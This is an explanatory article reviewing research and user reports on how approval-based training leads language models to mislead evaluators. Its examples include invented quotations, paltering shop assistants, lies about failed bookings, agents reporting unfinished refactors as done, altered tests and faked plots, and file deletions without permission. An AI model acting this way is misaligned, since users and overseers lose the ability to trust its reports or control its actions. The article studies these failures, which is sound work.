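On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence. The untrained model's inventions were often nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's were good enough to persuade people. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model gave the wrong answer and supported it with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics and researchers' names. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases, the trained model picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who looked them up.

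The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model argued consistently for one option even when that option was wrong, and any fallacies in its reasoning were harder to spot.

In programming, evaluators typically caught the untrained model's wrong programs with the first test they wrote. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, and rejected the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent.

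The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up trying to follow the code and relied on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list.

During training, the errors changed in ways that suited the habits of the people checking them, a pattern that can't be seen in a single bad output. Wen and colleagues note that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way. They also found that a method for detecting deliberately planted misbehaviour from a model's internal activity did little better than chance on their models.

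### The missing stories

The importance of this study depends on its claim that the misleading behaviour came from standard training, not from anyone setting the models up to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this claim in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, though they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They had planned to build on the study, but when they ran its code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

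This was apparently because the models couldn't do the reading task. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 88.6 per cent of the stories in the training set and 86.4 per cent of those in the validation set as insufficient.

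The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument from the model being trained, but none of the story, so it could judge only whether the argument sounded right. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists these inputs, but according to their critics, the paper never discusses the omission or the shortening of the story. Under these conditions, the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer and would have received no extra reward for finding it, but it could still improve its score by arguing more persuasively.

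Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model after making several changes. They gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which could take in longer texts. They had the model reason before it answered, where the original had answered first and argued afterwards. They also changed the instructions so that the reward model could see which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy rose to about 70 per cent instead of staying near the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

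They report the final accuracy for this run as both 70 and 72 per cent, a minor discrepancy, but the starting accuracy as both 36 and 49 per cent. The lower starting figure probably reflects unfinished answers. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before naming an option, and if those answers counted as wrong, accuracy could easily fall below chance. Training improved accuracy by at least 20 points on either starting figure.

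It's harder to say which change was responsible. When Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the stories to learn the task. But even without them, training no longer produced reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. They did not test whether the new model or the new instructions prevented it. Marking quotations may have helped, since it gives the reward model an automatic check for invented evidence, one of the original model's most effective tactics.

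This definition of reward hacking also excludes the original result from Wen and colleagues, because it requires correctness to fall. In their study, human evaluators' approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors were. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time might still have learned to make its errors very hard to catch. The worked example with the gullible evaluator had both more correct answers and a higher false positive rate.

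They did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. So the critique weakens the programming result less than the two reading results, even though the programming result had few evaluators.

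### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information so that it would imitate people in a hurry, who can't check every answer against a long document. They wrote that they had intended the evaluators' flaws but not the deception. They had never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or designed a reward for deceiving people. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford the computing power that the largest laboratories use for long texts. They conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

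This is partly persuasive, because many people who ask an AI to summarise a report haven't read it, so their ratings depend on how the summary sounds. A reward model that learns from such ratings would have much the same weakness as the one in the experiment, and the model trained with it could exploit that weakness without developers planning any deception.

But a hurried reader can at least search the document for a suspicious quotation, as the study's own evaluators could, while a judge with no document can't. The reply also doesn't explain why the model writing the answers had so little of the story. Hurried judges are a reason to limit what the evaluator knows, but shortening the story also limited what the model knew, and a real assistant answering questions about a document normally gets the document.

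The dispute supports the claim that training on approval is likely to teach persuasion when the model has no good way of being right, or when being right doesn't affect its score. Both conditions held for most of the reading questions in the original experiment. When the model had the story and the reward model could check the answer against it, being right became a practical way to earn more reward, and the model became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, models also became more accurate when the reward depended on accuracy.

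### Training past the peak

Experiments from 2026 also show that approval can be a useful training signal at first and later become misleading. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model read each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of readings in which it accepted the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

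This evaluator could see the whole problem and the full final written solution, and the model was capable of improving. The model's accuracy on new problems started slightly below the evaluator's own, which was about 67 per cent, and peaked at about 73 per cent. It then fell while the model's reward kept rising, and the evaluator's verdicts became steadily less reliable. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77 per cent. With an even weaker evaluator, accuracy began to fall sooner.

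Kenton and colleagues could see the peak in accuracy only because they had the correct answers. On a hard-to-check task, a developer would see the reward rising throughout. Adding a second player to criticise each solution before the evaluator judged it kept accuracy near a slightly higher peak of about 75 per cent for much longer. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because the evaluator favoured longer text, and without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing more.

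*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in a model that was its own evaluator. The reward came from the model's answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether they were correct. Accuracy improved strongly at first but collapsed when the researchers kept training long after that, and the model's reasoning became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Giving the evaluator the right answer for 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. If this holds elsewhere, a small amount of reliable checking could prevent similar failures. The evaluators in both studies were AIs, though, so neither study shows when training on people's approval would start to make outputs worse.

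### Customers who cannot see the product

Another set of experiments looks at evaluators who depend on the model for information. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates an online shop in which the assistant has a table of each product's features and the customer doesn't. The customer asks about a feature, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, then chooses one of three products or none and rates the service. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer and the evaluator.

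The researchers scored each purchase separately from the rating. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. A customer who bought a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close the price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. As training went on, ratings rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero, which means that customers did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

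The researchers then changed when the customer gave the rating. When the customer found out whether the product had the feature before rating, training raised the purchase score as well as the ratings. This supports the same conclusion as the comparison in the dispute over the missing stories, but it is a cleaner test because the training method and the model stayed the same, while several things changed at once in that dispute. In an online study with human participants, the assistant trained on these later ratings also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings.

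*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how the shop assistants trained on immediate ratings misled their customers. Its title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to the truth. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The assistant's table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version, showed that it lacked the feature in another, and didn't specify in the third. The results below are for Llama-3-8B, one of the two models they tested.

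| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. Before training, with the three versions equally common, 73 per cent of its claims that a product had the feature were correct according to the table, but after training only 39 per cent were. A third would be correct if the claims had nothing to do with the table, so after training a customer could learn very little from such a claim.

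The paper sorts misleading language into four categories. Empty rhetoric is fluent text with no substance. Weasel words are vague phrases, such as "many experts say", that avoid a commitment. Unverified claims are confident statements without evidence. Paltering is using true statements to give a false impression, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and omits its risks. When a customer asked for an OLED television, the assistant said before training that two of the products had no panel type specified and that the third was not OLED. After training, it said the first two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, the usual selling points of an OLED screen.

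The paper reports that all four categories became more common in the shop, with paltering up by 57.8 per cent, unverified claims by 55.6, empty rhetoric by 39.8 and weasel words by 26.8. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent.

The researchers estimated how much each category of this language lowered the purchase score while holding the other three fixed. After training, empty rhetoric and weasel words had no clear effect, and unverified claims lowered the score about as much as before. The drop from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is worrying for anyone who relies on fact-checking, since every statement in a paltering answer may be true.

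The researchers also compared the models' claims with what the models seemed to believe. They estimated belief by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability that the model gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 if the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the trained model had mainly stopped reporting the information in its table, rather than become confused about the products. This is evidence that a model can represent a flaw in its own answer, though a probability from a multiple-choice question is a rough measure of belief.

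### How far the shop generalizes

The shop experiment is close to a worst case. The customer knew almost nothing except what the assistant told them, they gave their rating before they could find out whether the purchase was disappointing, and the preference data came from this one kind of conversation. Developers usually train an assistant on many tasks, including some where false claims are easy to catch.

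*Machine Bullshit* also tested the trained assistant outside the shop, in conversations its training had never included, and found the same behaviour in a much weaker form. On 2,400 scenarios involving 100 other kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and estate agents, the four categories increased by 7.9 to 9.9 per cent. On political questions, they increased by 4.1 to 9.8 per cent.

Even these smaller figures depend on labels that people find hard to apply. An AI model applied the labels, and the researchers checked them against human judgements in two studies with 1,500 participants in total. The AI matched the majority verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but the humans agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The false claims about product features are much firmer evidence,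 because the researchers could compare each one with the assistant's own table.

RLHF does not explain all language of this kind. When the researchers asked various commercial and open models to reason before answering, most produced more empty rhetoric and paltering, without any further training. Telling the models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four categories. On political topics, where weasel words were the most common category, a vague answer may sometimes be reasonable.

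### Learning whom to mislead

In these experiments, the model had no information that distinguished one evaluator from another. But an assistant trained on its own users' ratings can infer something about the person who will rate it from the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied how a model uses that information.

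The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that simulated users had rated highest and lowest. In one setting, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

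In a setting that resembled therapy, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated the assistant well if it encouraged them, which it learned to do. Most real users wouldn't reward this, so the researchers made only some of the users vulnerable. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended heavily on the assistant. The rest seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

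In this experiment, training on approval produced behaviour that depended on who was watching. The model misbehaved only with people who would reward it for doing so, though nobody had given it a goal beyond good ratings. An auditor who resembled the majority of users, who weren't vulnerable, would have seen nothing wrong. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change after training, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they showed no difference from the original model.

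Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour, with limited success. Mixing in conventional safety training had little effect even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another AI remove harmful conversations before each round. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Evaluators who reject only the errors they can see similarly leave room for less visible ones.

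When the researchers let the model reason privately before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning, but they don't treat it as proof of what the model intended, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users vulnerable. They admit that one setting, where users felt better after doing something harmful and then gave better ratings, was unrealistic, but argue that the problem would arise even if only a small minority of real users behaved this way. They also note that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and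 can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This suggests that results from one kind of feedback may not hold for the other.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, a similar problem appeared in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

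In an explanation published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case is weaker evidence about causes than the laboratory studies, but it involved a model in everyday use.

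The update had also passed OpenAI's checks. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and then relied partly on users' approval to decide whether the model was ready.

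## How common it is in the work of current AI agents

Controlled experiments can show that approval training produces convincing errors, but not how often they occur in everyday work. Such errors are hard to count because users who accept them don't know they are errors. Most of the evidence about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files on their own, comes from a few users who checked the work closely.

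### Unfinished work presented as finished

The fullest account is by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who in April 2026 described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.5 a large task without a precise specification, it fairly consistently left parts out and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the difficult parts, especially when nobody would immediately notice they were missing. Its closing report usually contained a long list of things it had done, sometimes with check marks, and either played down the missing parts or didn't mention them.

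In one case, an AI set up new computers for Greenblatt using an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI reported only that the task was done, and he found out when he tried to use the computers. In another, he had several AIs work separately on raising a numerical score, then asked a model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored much better by blatantly cheating. The model didn't flag this, so Greenblatt wasted time having it merge and tune the results. When he asked, it told him about the cheating immediately.

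Greenblatt found the habit hard to stop with instructions. He told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and resist its tendency to stop early, but it often stopped early anyway. He then gave it a checklist to complete before finishing, and added a program that wouldn't let it stop until it wrote a set sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote the sentence when it was plainly untrue. When an AI reviewer told it that work was missing, it would say it was short of time, although it had no time limit. He eventually found a set-up that mostly worked, but it made the agents slower and their work more bloated.

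He also noticed that the models almost never said they might have done a poor job. They reported success with confidence, or they blamed a failure on something outside their control, sometimes calling a result impossible when it was only difficult.

### The refactoring job

Greenblatt's most detailed example is refactoring, which means reorganising existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to convert a Python project to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something to finish. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes, included testing them, and made it fairly clear that the whole project should end up asynchronous.

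The model then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but left the project using the old ones by default. It didn't add any of the interruptions or do any testing. The project's existing tests all passed, but only because they ran the old, unchanged code. When Greenblatt quickly tried the result, it didn't work.

The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the model still didn't mention that much of the job was missing. He had to ask whether it had actually carried out the refactor before it said that it hadn't.

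Greenblatt then explicitly told the model to remove the old functions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this and again didn't mention the rest. He suspects this was partly because the tests called the old functions. The model would have had to change the tests or let them fail, and he thinks training had punished both. Switching the tests to the new functions would also have made it more obvious if the new code didn't work. He had to ask the model several times to check whether it had finished.

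Greenblatt sees a mixture of inability and misaligned behaviour here. Inability could explain why the code was incomplete, but not the report. The model could tell the job was unfinished, because it said so when he asked directly. The phrase about backward compatibility made an omission look like a design decision. A user who read the report and saw the tests pass would probably have approved the work. That fits approval selection better than plain inability, although a single job can't show what training rewarded.

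### Which tasks bring it out

Greenblatt saw these problems mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, unlike ordinary software engineering or hard to check with a program. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, with one agent planning the work and delegating parts of it to others. Much of this work is at the limit of what the models can do. He expects people who do typical programming and supervise the AI closely to run into these problems less.

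The amount of work a model had already done also affected when it stopped. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its limit of around 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens and tended to stop early at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000. It left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger window. If training penalised long attempts or cut them off, a model could learn to stop early without learning anything about evaluators, but that wouldn't explain why it called the work complete.

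In his use, Opus 4.6 cheated much more than Opus 4.5, though he switched models around the time he began assigning tasks that invite cheating. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and the cheat was close to something the model had a good reason to do. In security work, for example, simulating part of an attack can be useful while developing the rest, but the models sometimes presented a mostly simulated attack as a full success.

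On some kinds of task with these properties, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. He doesn't know how far that figure applies elsewhere, and he published no count of tasks or attempts. The figure also comes from one expert with unusual habits, who was working where he expected the models to do worst.

Other users report similar behaviour in more ordinary programming. One programmer wrote in the discussion of the Redwood Research post that, several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the failing test had already been failing. It had also never completed a refactor for him that affected more than about a hundred places in the code, and it never admitted that the work was incomplete. A commenter on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* thought most people would agree that models cheat fairly regularly in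 everyday coding. These reports make it less likely that only Greenblatt has this problem. We can't estimate a rate from them, because people with no complaints have less reason to join such a discussion.

Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that by April 2027 the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be virtually gone. The forecasts cover tasks like his own, adjusted to be as hard for the models available then as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He also thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it, which are the tasks where the problem is hardest to notice.

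### Replies from the companies

Two researchers at AI companies replied to Greenblatt, and neither denied that the behaviour exists. Sam Marks of Anthropic wrote in the Redwood Research discussion that he already knew about it but had thought it was somewhat rarer than he now believed. He thought Greenblatt's way of working brought it out more reliably than most of the uses Marks had seen.

Marks still calls current AIs "pretty aligned" because he sees no sign of several worse things that people had thought possible at this level of ability, such as strategically seeking power. He thinks the models follow simple habits that happen to misrepresent their work, which makes the problem easier to detect and measure than scheming would be. That may be true, but the problem was evidently still hard enough to measure that a researcher at the company that makes the models misjudged how common it was.

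Boaz Barak of OpenAI said he generally agreed with Marks. In March 2026, he had published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, whose curves illustrate his intuitions and don't plot data. He wrote that models become more aligned by several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the Redwood Research discussion, he saw Greenblatt's observations as fitting this pattern. He thinks the problem is real and that companies are making progress on it, but that they are putting AIs into high-stakes work faster than they are fixing it.

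Neither gave a rate. Their companies are much better placed than Greenblatt to produce one, since they can see how people use their models and can run the same test thousands of times.

### What the companies measure

Developers publish some of their tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the new model "on essentially every dimension we can measure, the best-aligned model" it had released. Greenblatt was sceptical, partly because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had also led him to expect well-behaved models.

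In one of the card's tests, the model gets a programming task that it can't complete legitimately, along with clear instructions not to cheat, and the testers record how often it cheats anyway. Greenblatt reports a rate of about 20 per cent for Mythos Preview, similar to earlier models, although he guesses that Anthropic was trying to bring it down. Few real tasks are impossible, so this isn't an estimate of how often the model cheats in general. It also doesn't measure how often the model hides its cheating, since a model that cheats might still say so in its report.

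The card also reports that early versions of Mythos Preview took steps to hide their mistakes, at a rate that Anthropic called very low. Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version. Its later system card for Opus 4.7 gave more examples from various versions of Mythos Preview. In one, which a reader described in the Redwood Research discussion, the model had never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it.

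A test for active concealment will miss most of what Greenblatt complained about. The AI that set up his computers didn't mention the script's errors, but it took no steps to hide them. A model could get a perfect score on such a test and still leave out every failure its user doesn't ask about.

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). In one example, a user had asked it to modify code that didn't exist. False claims about impossible tasks are easy to identify because nobody could have done the work. The more usual case, in which an agent does 70 per cent of a job and reports that it did all of it, is harder to detect because somebody has to work out what the other 30 per cent should have been.

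Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of Greenblatt's post. In the announcement, quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Anthropic says users report that they can hand over their hardest coding work "with confidence". This is weak evidence of honest reporting, because users would also become more confident if the model had only got better at making unfinished work look finished. One user in the Redwood Research discussion said he had checked for some of the behaviours on Greenblatt's list and found that Opus 4.7 had improved, particularly at completing whole tasks. He had also heard from a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks that Anthropic had introduced new rules to prevent some of this behaviour.

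Comparing models is difficult even with a good test. Greenblatt points out that misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that this limit shifts as models improve. Tasks that strained Opus 4.5 may be easy for its successors, which would then look more honest even if they were just as likely to misbehave on work that is hard for them. Anthropic has since released several models, and someone would have to test them on harder tasks to find out whether they behave better.

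### A physicist's plots

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, found similar problems when he used Claude to write a paper on high-energy theory. The longer he looked, the more small alterations he found. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors, and Schwartz wrote that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice".

After a few more days, Schwartz seemed to have cleared up the mistakes, and Claude found none when he asked it to check the work again. He then had it draw a plot with an uncertainty band, a shaded region showing how far the true result might lie from the calculated one. He had specified three sources of uncertainty, but Claude decided one was too large and left it out. It then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. The plot looked great, and Schwartz concluded that he had to check every step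 himself.

Claude may have made these alterations partly because it couldn't find the original errors. But it could have left the two curves apart and said that it couldn't find the error. Every alteration Schwartz describes moved the plot towards the matching curves, narrow band and smooth line that a physicist hopes to see. A product fault would be unlikely to do that repeatedly. Approval selection would, and imitation might, because human scientists have also tidied up plots and a model could have learned the practice from their work. Schwartz's phrase about hoping he wouldn't notice is his interpretation, and the alterations alone don't show that Claude had that hope.

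### Eighty files, and seven thousand sessions

Nolan reports a case she heard from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent supplied a full report and said it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11.

This story reached print at third hand, and nobody has published the agent's record of its work. If the story is accurate, inability is a poor explanation, because an agent that can open 11 files can open another. A product fault, such as running out of room, might have made the agent stop, but that explanation would also have to account for its report on 69 files it never saw. The user could read the report but had to check separately which files the agent had opened. Approval training would be expected to teach an agent to exploit this kind of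 gap between visible and invisible work.

The largest collection of cases, an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions, supports a different conclusion. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chip maker AMD, published it in April 2026. According to Nolan, she concluded that the tool had become "lazy". It cut its reasoning short, avoided responsibility and chose the easiest or fastest action over the best one. Anthropic later blamed a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise that had unintentionally made it lazy.

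A product fault is probably the best explanation for what Laurenzo found. She described a tool that had got worse, and a change in the product could explain that more simply than a habit the model had all along. However, this explanation comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem a fixable bug, and asking a model to be brief would not obviously make it avoid responsibility. Still, without Anthropic's explanation, an outside observer could easily have attributed all the sessions to the model's training. Similar complaints by other users may also have had unidentified causes in the product.

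Pressure to save money can make a model do less even if its evaluators never make a mistake. Aditya Singhal, an Amazon scientist whom Nolan quotes, says that graders prefer long answers, which cost more, so developers reward brevity to offset that preference. When they overdo it, he says, models quietly do less than users asked. A model rewarded both for short attempts and for satisfying evaluators can therefore have a reason to stop early and not mention it.

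Some conspicuous failures have nothing to do with looking good. Nolan also describes complaints from several developers that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted files without permission. An agent running the Sol version of the model deleted almost everything on the Mac of an investor who had loosened the usual safety restrictions. Another user lost a production database, and the model later wrote that it had deleted the data by mistake while running tests. Whatever caused these errors, users notice them quickly and an evaluator would not overlook them.

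### When cheating counts as success

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. For example, a hypothetical model honestly completes most tasks that would take a person up to ten hours, but few longer ones. On many of the longer tasks, it passes the automatic tests without doing the work. Its horizon is about ten hours if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the model may appear to complete more than half of even the longest tasks, which would put its horizon beyond them.

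In this example, cheating on the long tasks is enough to raise the estimate, even if the model doesn't cheat on most of its tasks. A developer who accepted the automatic scores would greatly overestimate what the model could do.

If a real model did this, a product fault would be an unlikely cause, because faults seldom raise a score. Inability might explain why the model didn't solve the long tasks honestly, but plenty of systems fail at a task without finding a way to pass its test. Selection would better explain why this model found one, with automatic tests rather than a person as the evaluator. The scores alone wouldn't show whether the model would have presented its cheating to a user as honest work.

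### Scattered mistakes and mistakes that lean

None of these cases gives a share of all AI errors. They do suggest a way to estimate one, which is to ask whether a model's mistakes scatter in all directions or lean one way. Statisticians call the lean bias and the scatter variance. If a model does the same task many times and its answers are numbers, then

average squared error = bias² + variance

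where the bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average.

Suppose four tests failed, and two agents each make four attempts to report the number. The first reports 2, 6, 3 and 5. Its average is right, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error of 2.5 is all variance. The second reports 0, 1, 0 and 1. Its average is 0.5, so its squared bias is 12.25 and its variance is only 0.25. The second agent is more consistent, but all its reports make the work look better than it is.

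In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) used this split to study how capable models fail. They define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, so it would be low in a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal and high in one that erred unpredictably. In their tests, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings but not all. They take these results as a reason to expect fewer failures in which an AI steadily pursues a bad goal.

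That finding appears to conflict with Greenblatt's, since he saw the bias most clearly on long tasks, but the two are compatible if an agent's errors vary from run to run while its reports consistently make the work look better than it is. An agent that attempts the same refactor ten times may break ten different things and write "done" every time. Scoring the results would then show mostly variance, while comparing the reports with the results would show mostly bias.

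Approval selection should produce a lean of this kind even in a model that starts without one. Suppose an untrained agent overstates its success in 10 per cent of its reports and understates it in another 10 per cent. The evaluator approves 80 per cent of the overstated reports, because it doesn't rerun the tests, and 30 per cent of the understated ones. If developers train the agent to imitate the approved reports, overstatements outnumber understatements by 8 to 3 after one round and by about 19 to 1 after three. An evaluator that always reran the tests would reject the overstated reports, so the lean wouldn't develop.

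Random error averages out over many attempts, like the noise in a grader's scores, but a consistent bias doesn't. The second agent's average is still wrong by three and a half tests, and its reports seem more trustworthy because they agree with each other.

Even if an AI's mistakes consistently make its work look better, that alone doesn't prove approval selection. The online shop's AI would also be wrong in the same direction every time if an ordinary error made it always run an outdated folder of tests. The mistakes that get past a user are also a biased sample, because users tend to investigate false alarms but not false all-clears. A fair test would check a random sample of reports, including rejected ones, across many kinds of task. If the mistakes are ordinary, some should make the work look worse than it is. Greenblatt's remark that he almost never saw a model doubt its own work suggests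 that few mistakes do this, but he wasn't taking a random sample.

The most telling comparison would be between evaluators who want different things. Greenblatt describes agents that play down problems in their work, and the head of a company that uses AI to check software for security flaws has described what seems to be the reverse. When the AI can't find a real flaw, it reports things that are true of the code but aren't problems. An agent that was merely too optimistic would say the code was fine whether it had written the code or been asked to criticise it. These agents play down problems in code they have written and report too many in code they are supposed to criticise, and both mistakes make them look as though they have done their job. A simpler explanation for the security reports is that the models take a request to look for problems as a hint that there are some, which Greenblatt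 found they sometimes do. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that most of the code it will see is sound and counting how often it still reports flaws that aren't problems.

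## What in the model produces the behaviour

An agent that plays down the faults in its own code and reports too many in someone else's may be repeating what worked in training. It may also be trying to score well, making claims without regard for the facts, or it may have convinced itself that its reports are accurate. These explanations can fit the same output, but they should lead to different behaviour in situations that training never covered, which matters to anyone relying on the model there.

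### Habits that paid off

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt speculates that a large part of "apparent-success-seeking", perhaps most of it, comes from a "kludge", a clumsy collection of motivations that performed well in training. The term therefore doesn't imply a single aim, though it may sound like one. He doesn't think the models have coherent misaligned goals or sabotage work on purpose.

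For a coding agent, the collection of habits might include making long lists of completed steps, skipping anything likely to fail visibly, and never questioning finished work. Each habit could have earned approval separately. Together they look like an effort to appear successful, even if nothing in the model represents that as an aim.

The best evidence for this account is that the habits appear even where they don't help. Opus 4.5 imagined time limits and rushed to finish before its context window filled up. Greenblatt suspects it learned the second habit because running out of space was risky in the older software it trained with. A model trying to please him had good reason to keep working, since he had told it to. He also noticed that models behave worse after seeing bad behaviour in earlier outputs, which would be odd if they were pursuing a steady aim.

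### Aiming at the score

Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model describes what else training might produce. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, he starts from a "cognitive pattern", roughly any part of the AI's internal processing that chooses actions. In the refund example, a pattern leads the AI to write "all tests pass". The evaluator approves, the approval becomes a high reward, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced the sentence, so the pattern still influences the AI after its release. Mallen expects a pattern to be more likely to survive the more its own actions in training contribute to this continued influence.

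Very different motives can lead an AI to write "all tests pass", and so do equally well in training. The AI might aim at something early in the chain of events that leads to reward, such as writing a reassuring sentence or agreeing with the user. A set of such motives is called a kludge. An AI that aims at the reward itself, or at having influence after release, is a fitness-seeker. An AI that wants influence only as a means to some long-term goal is a schemer.

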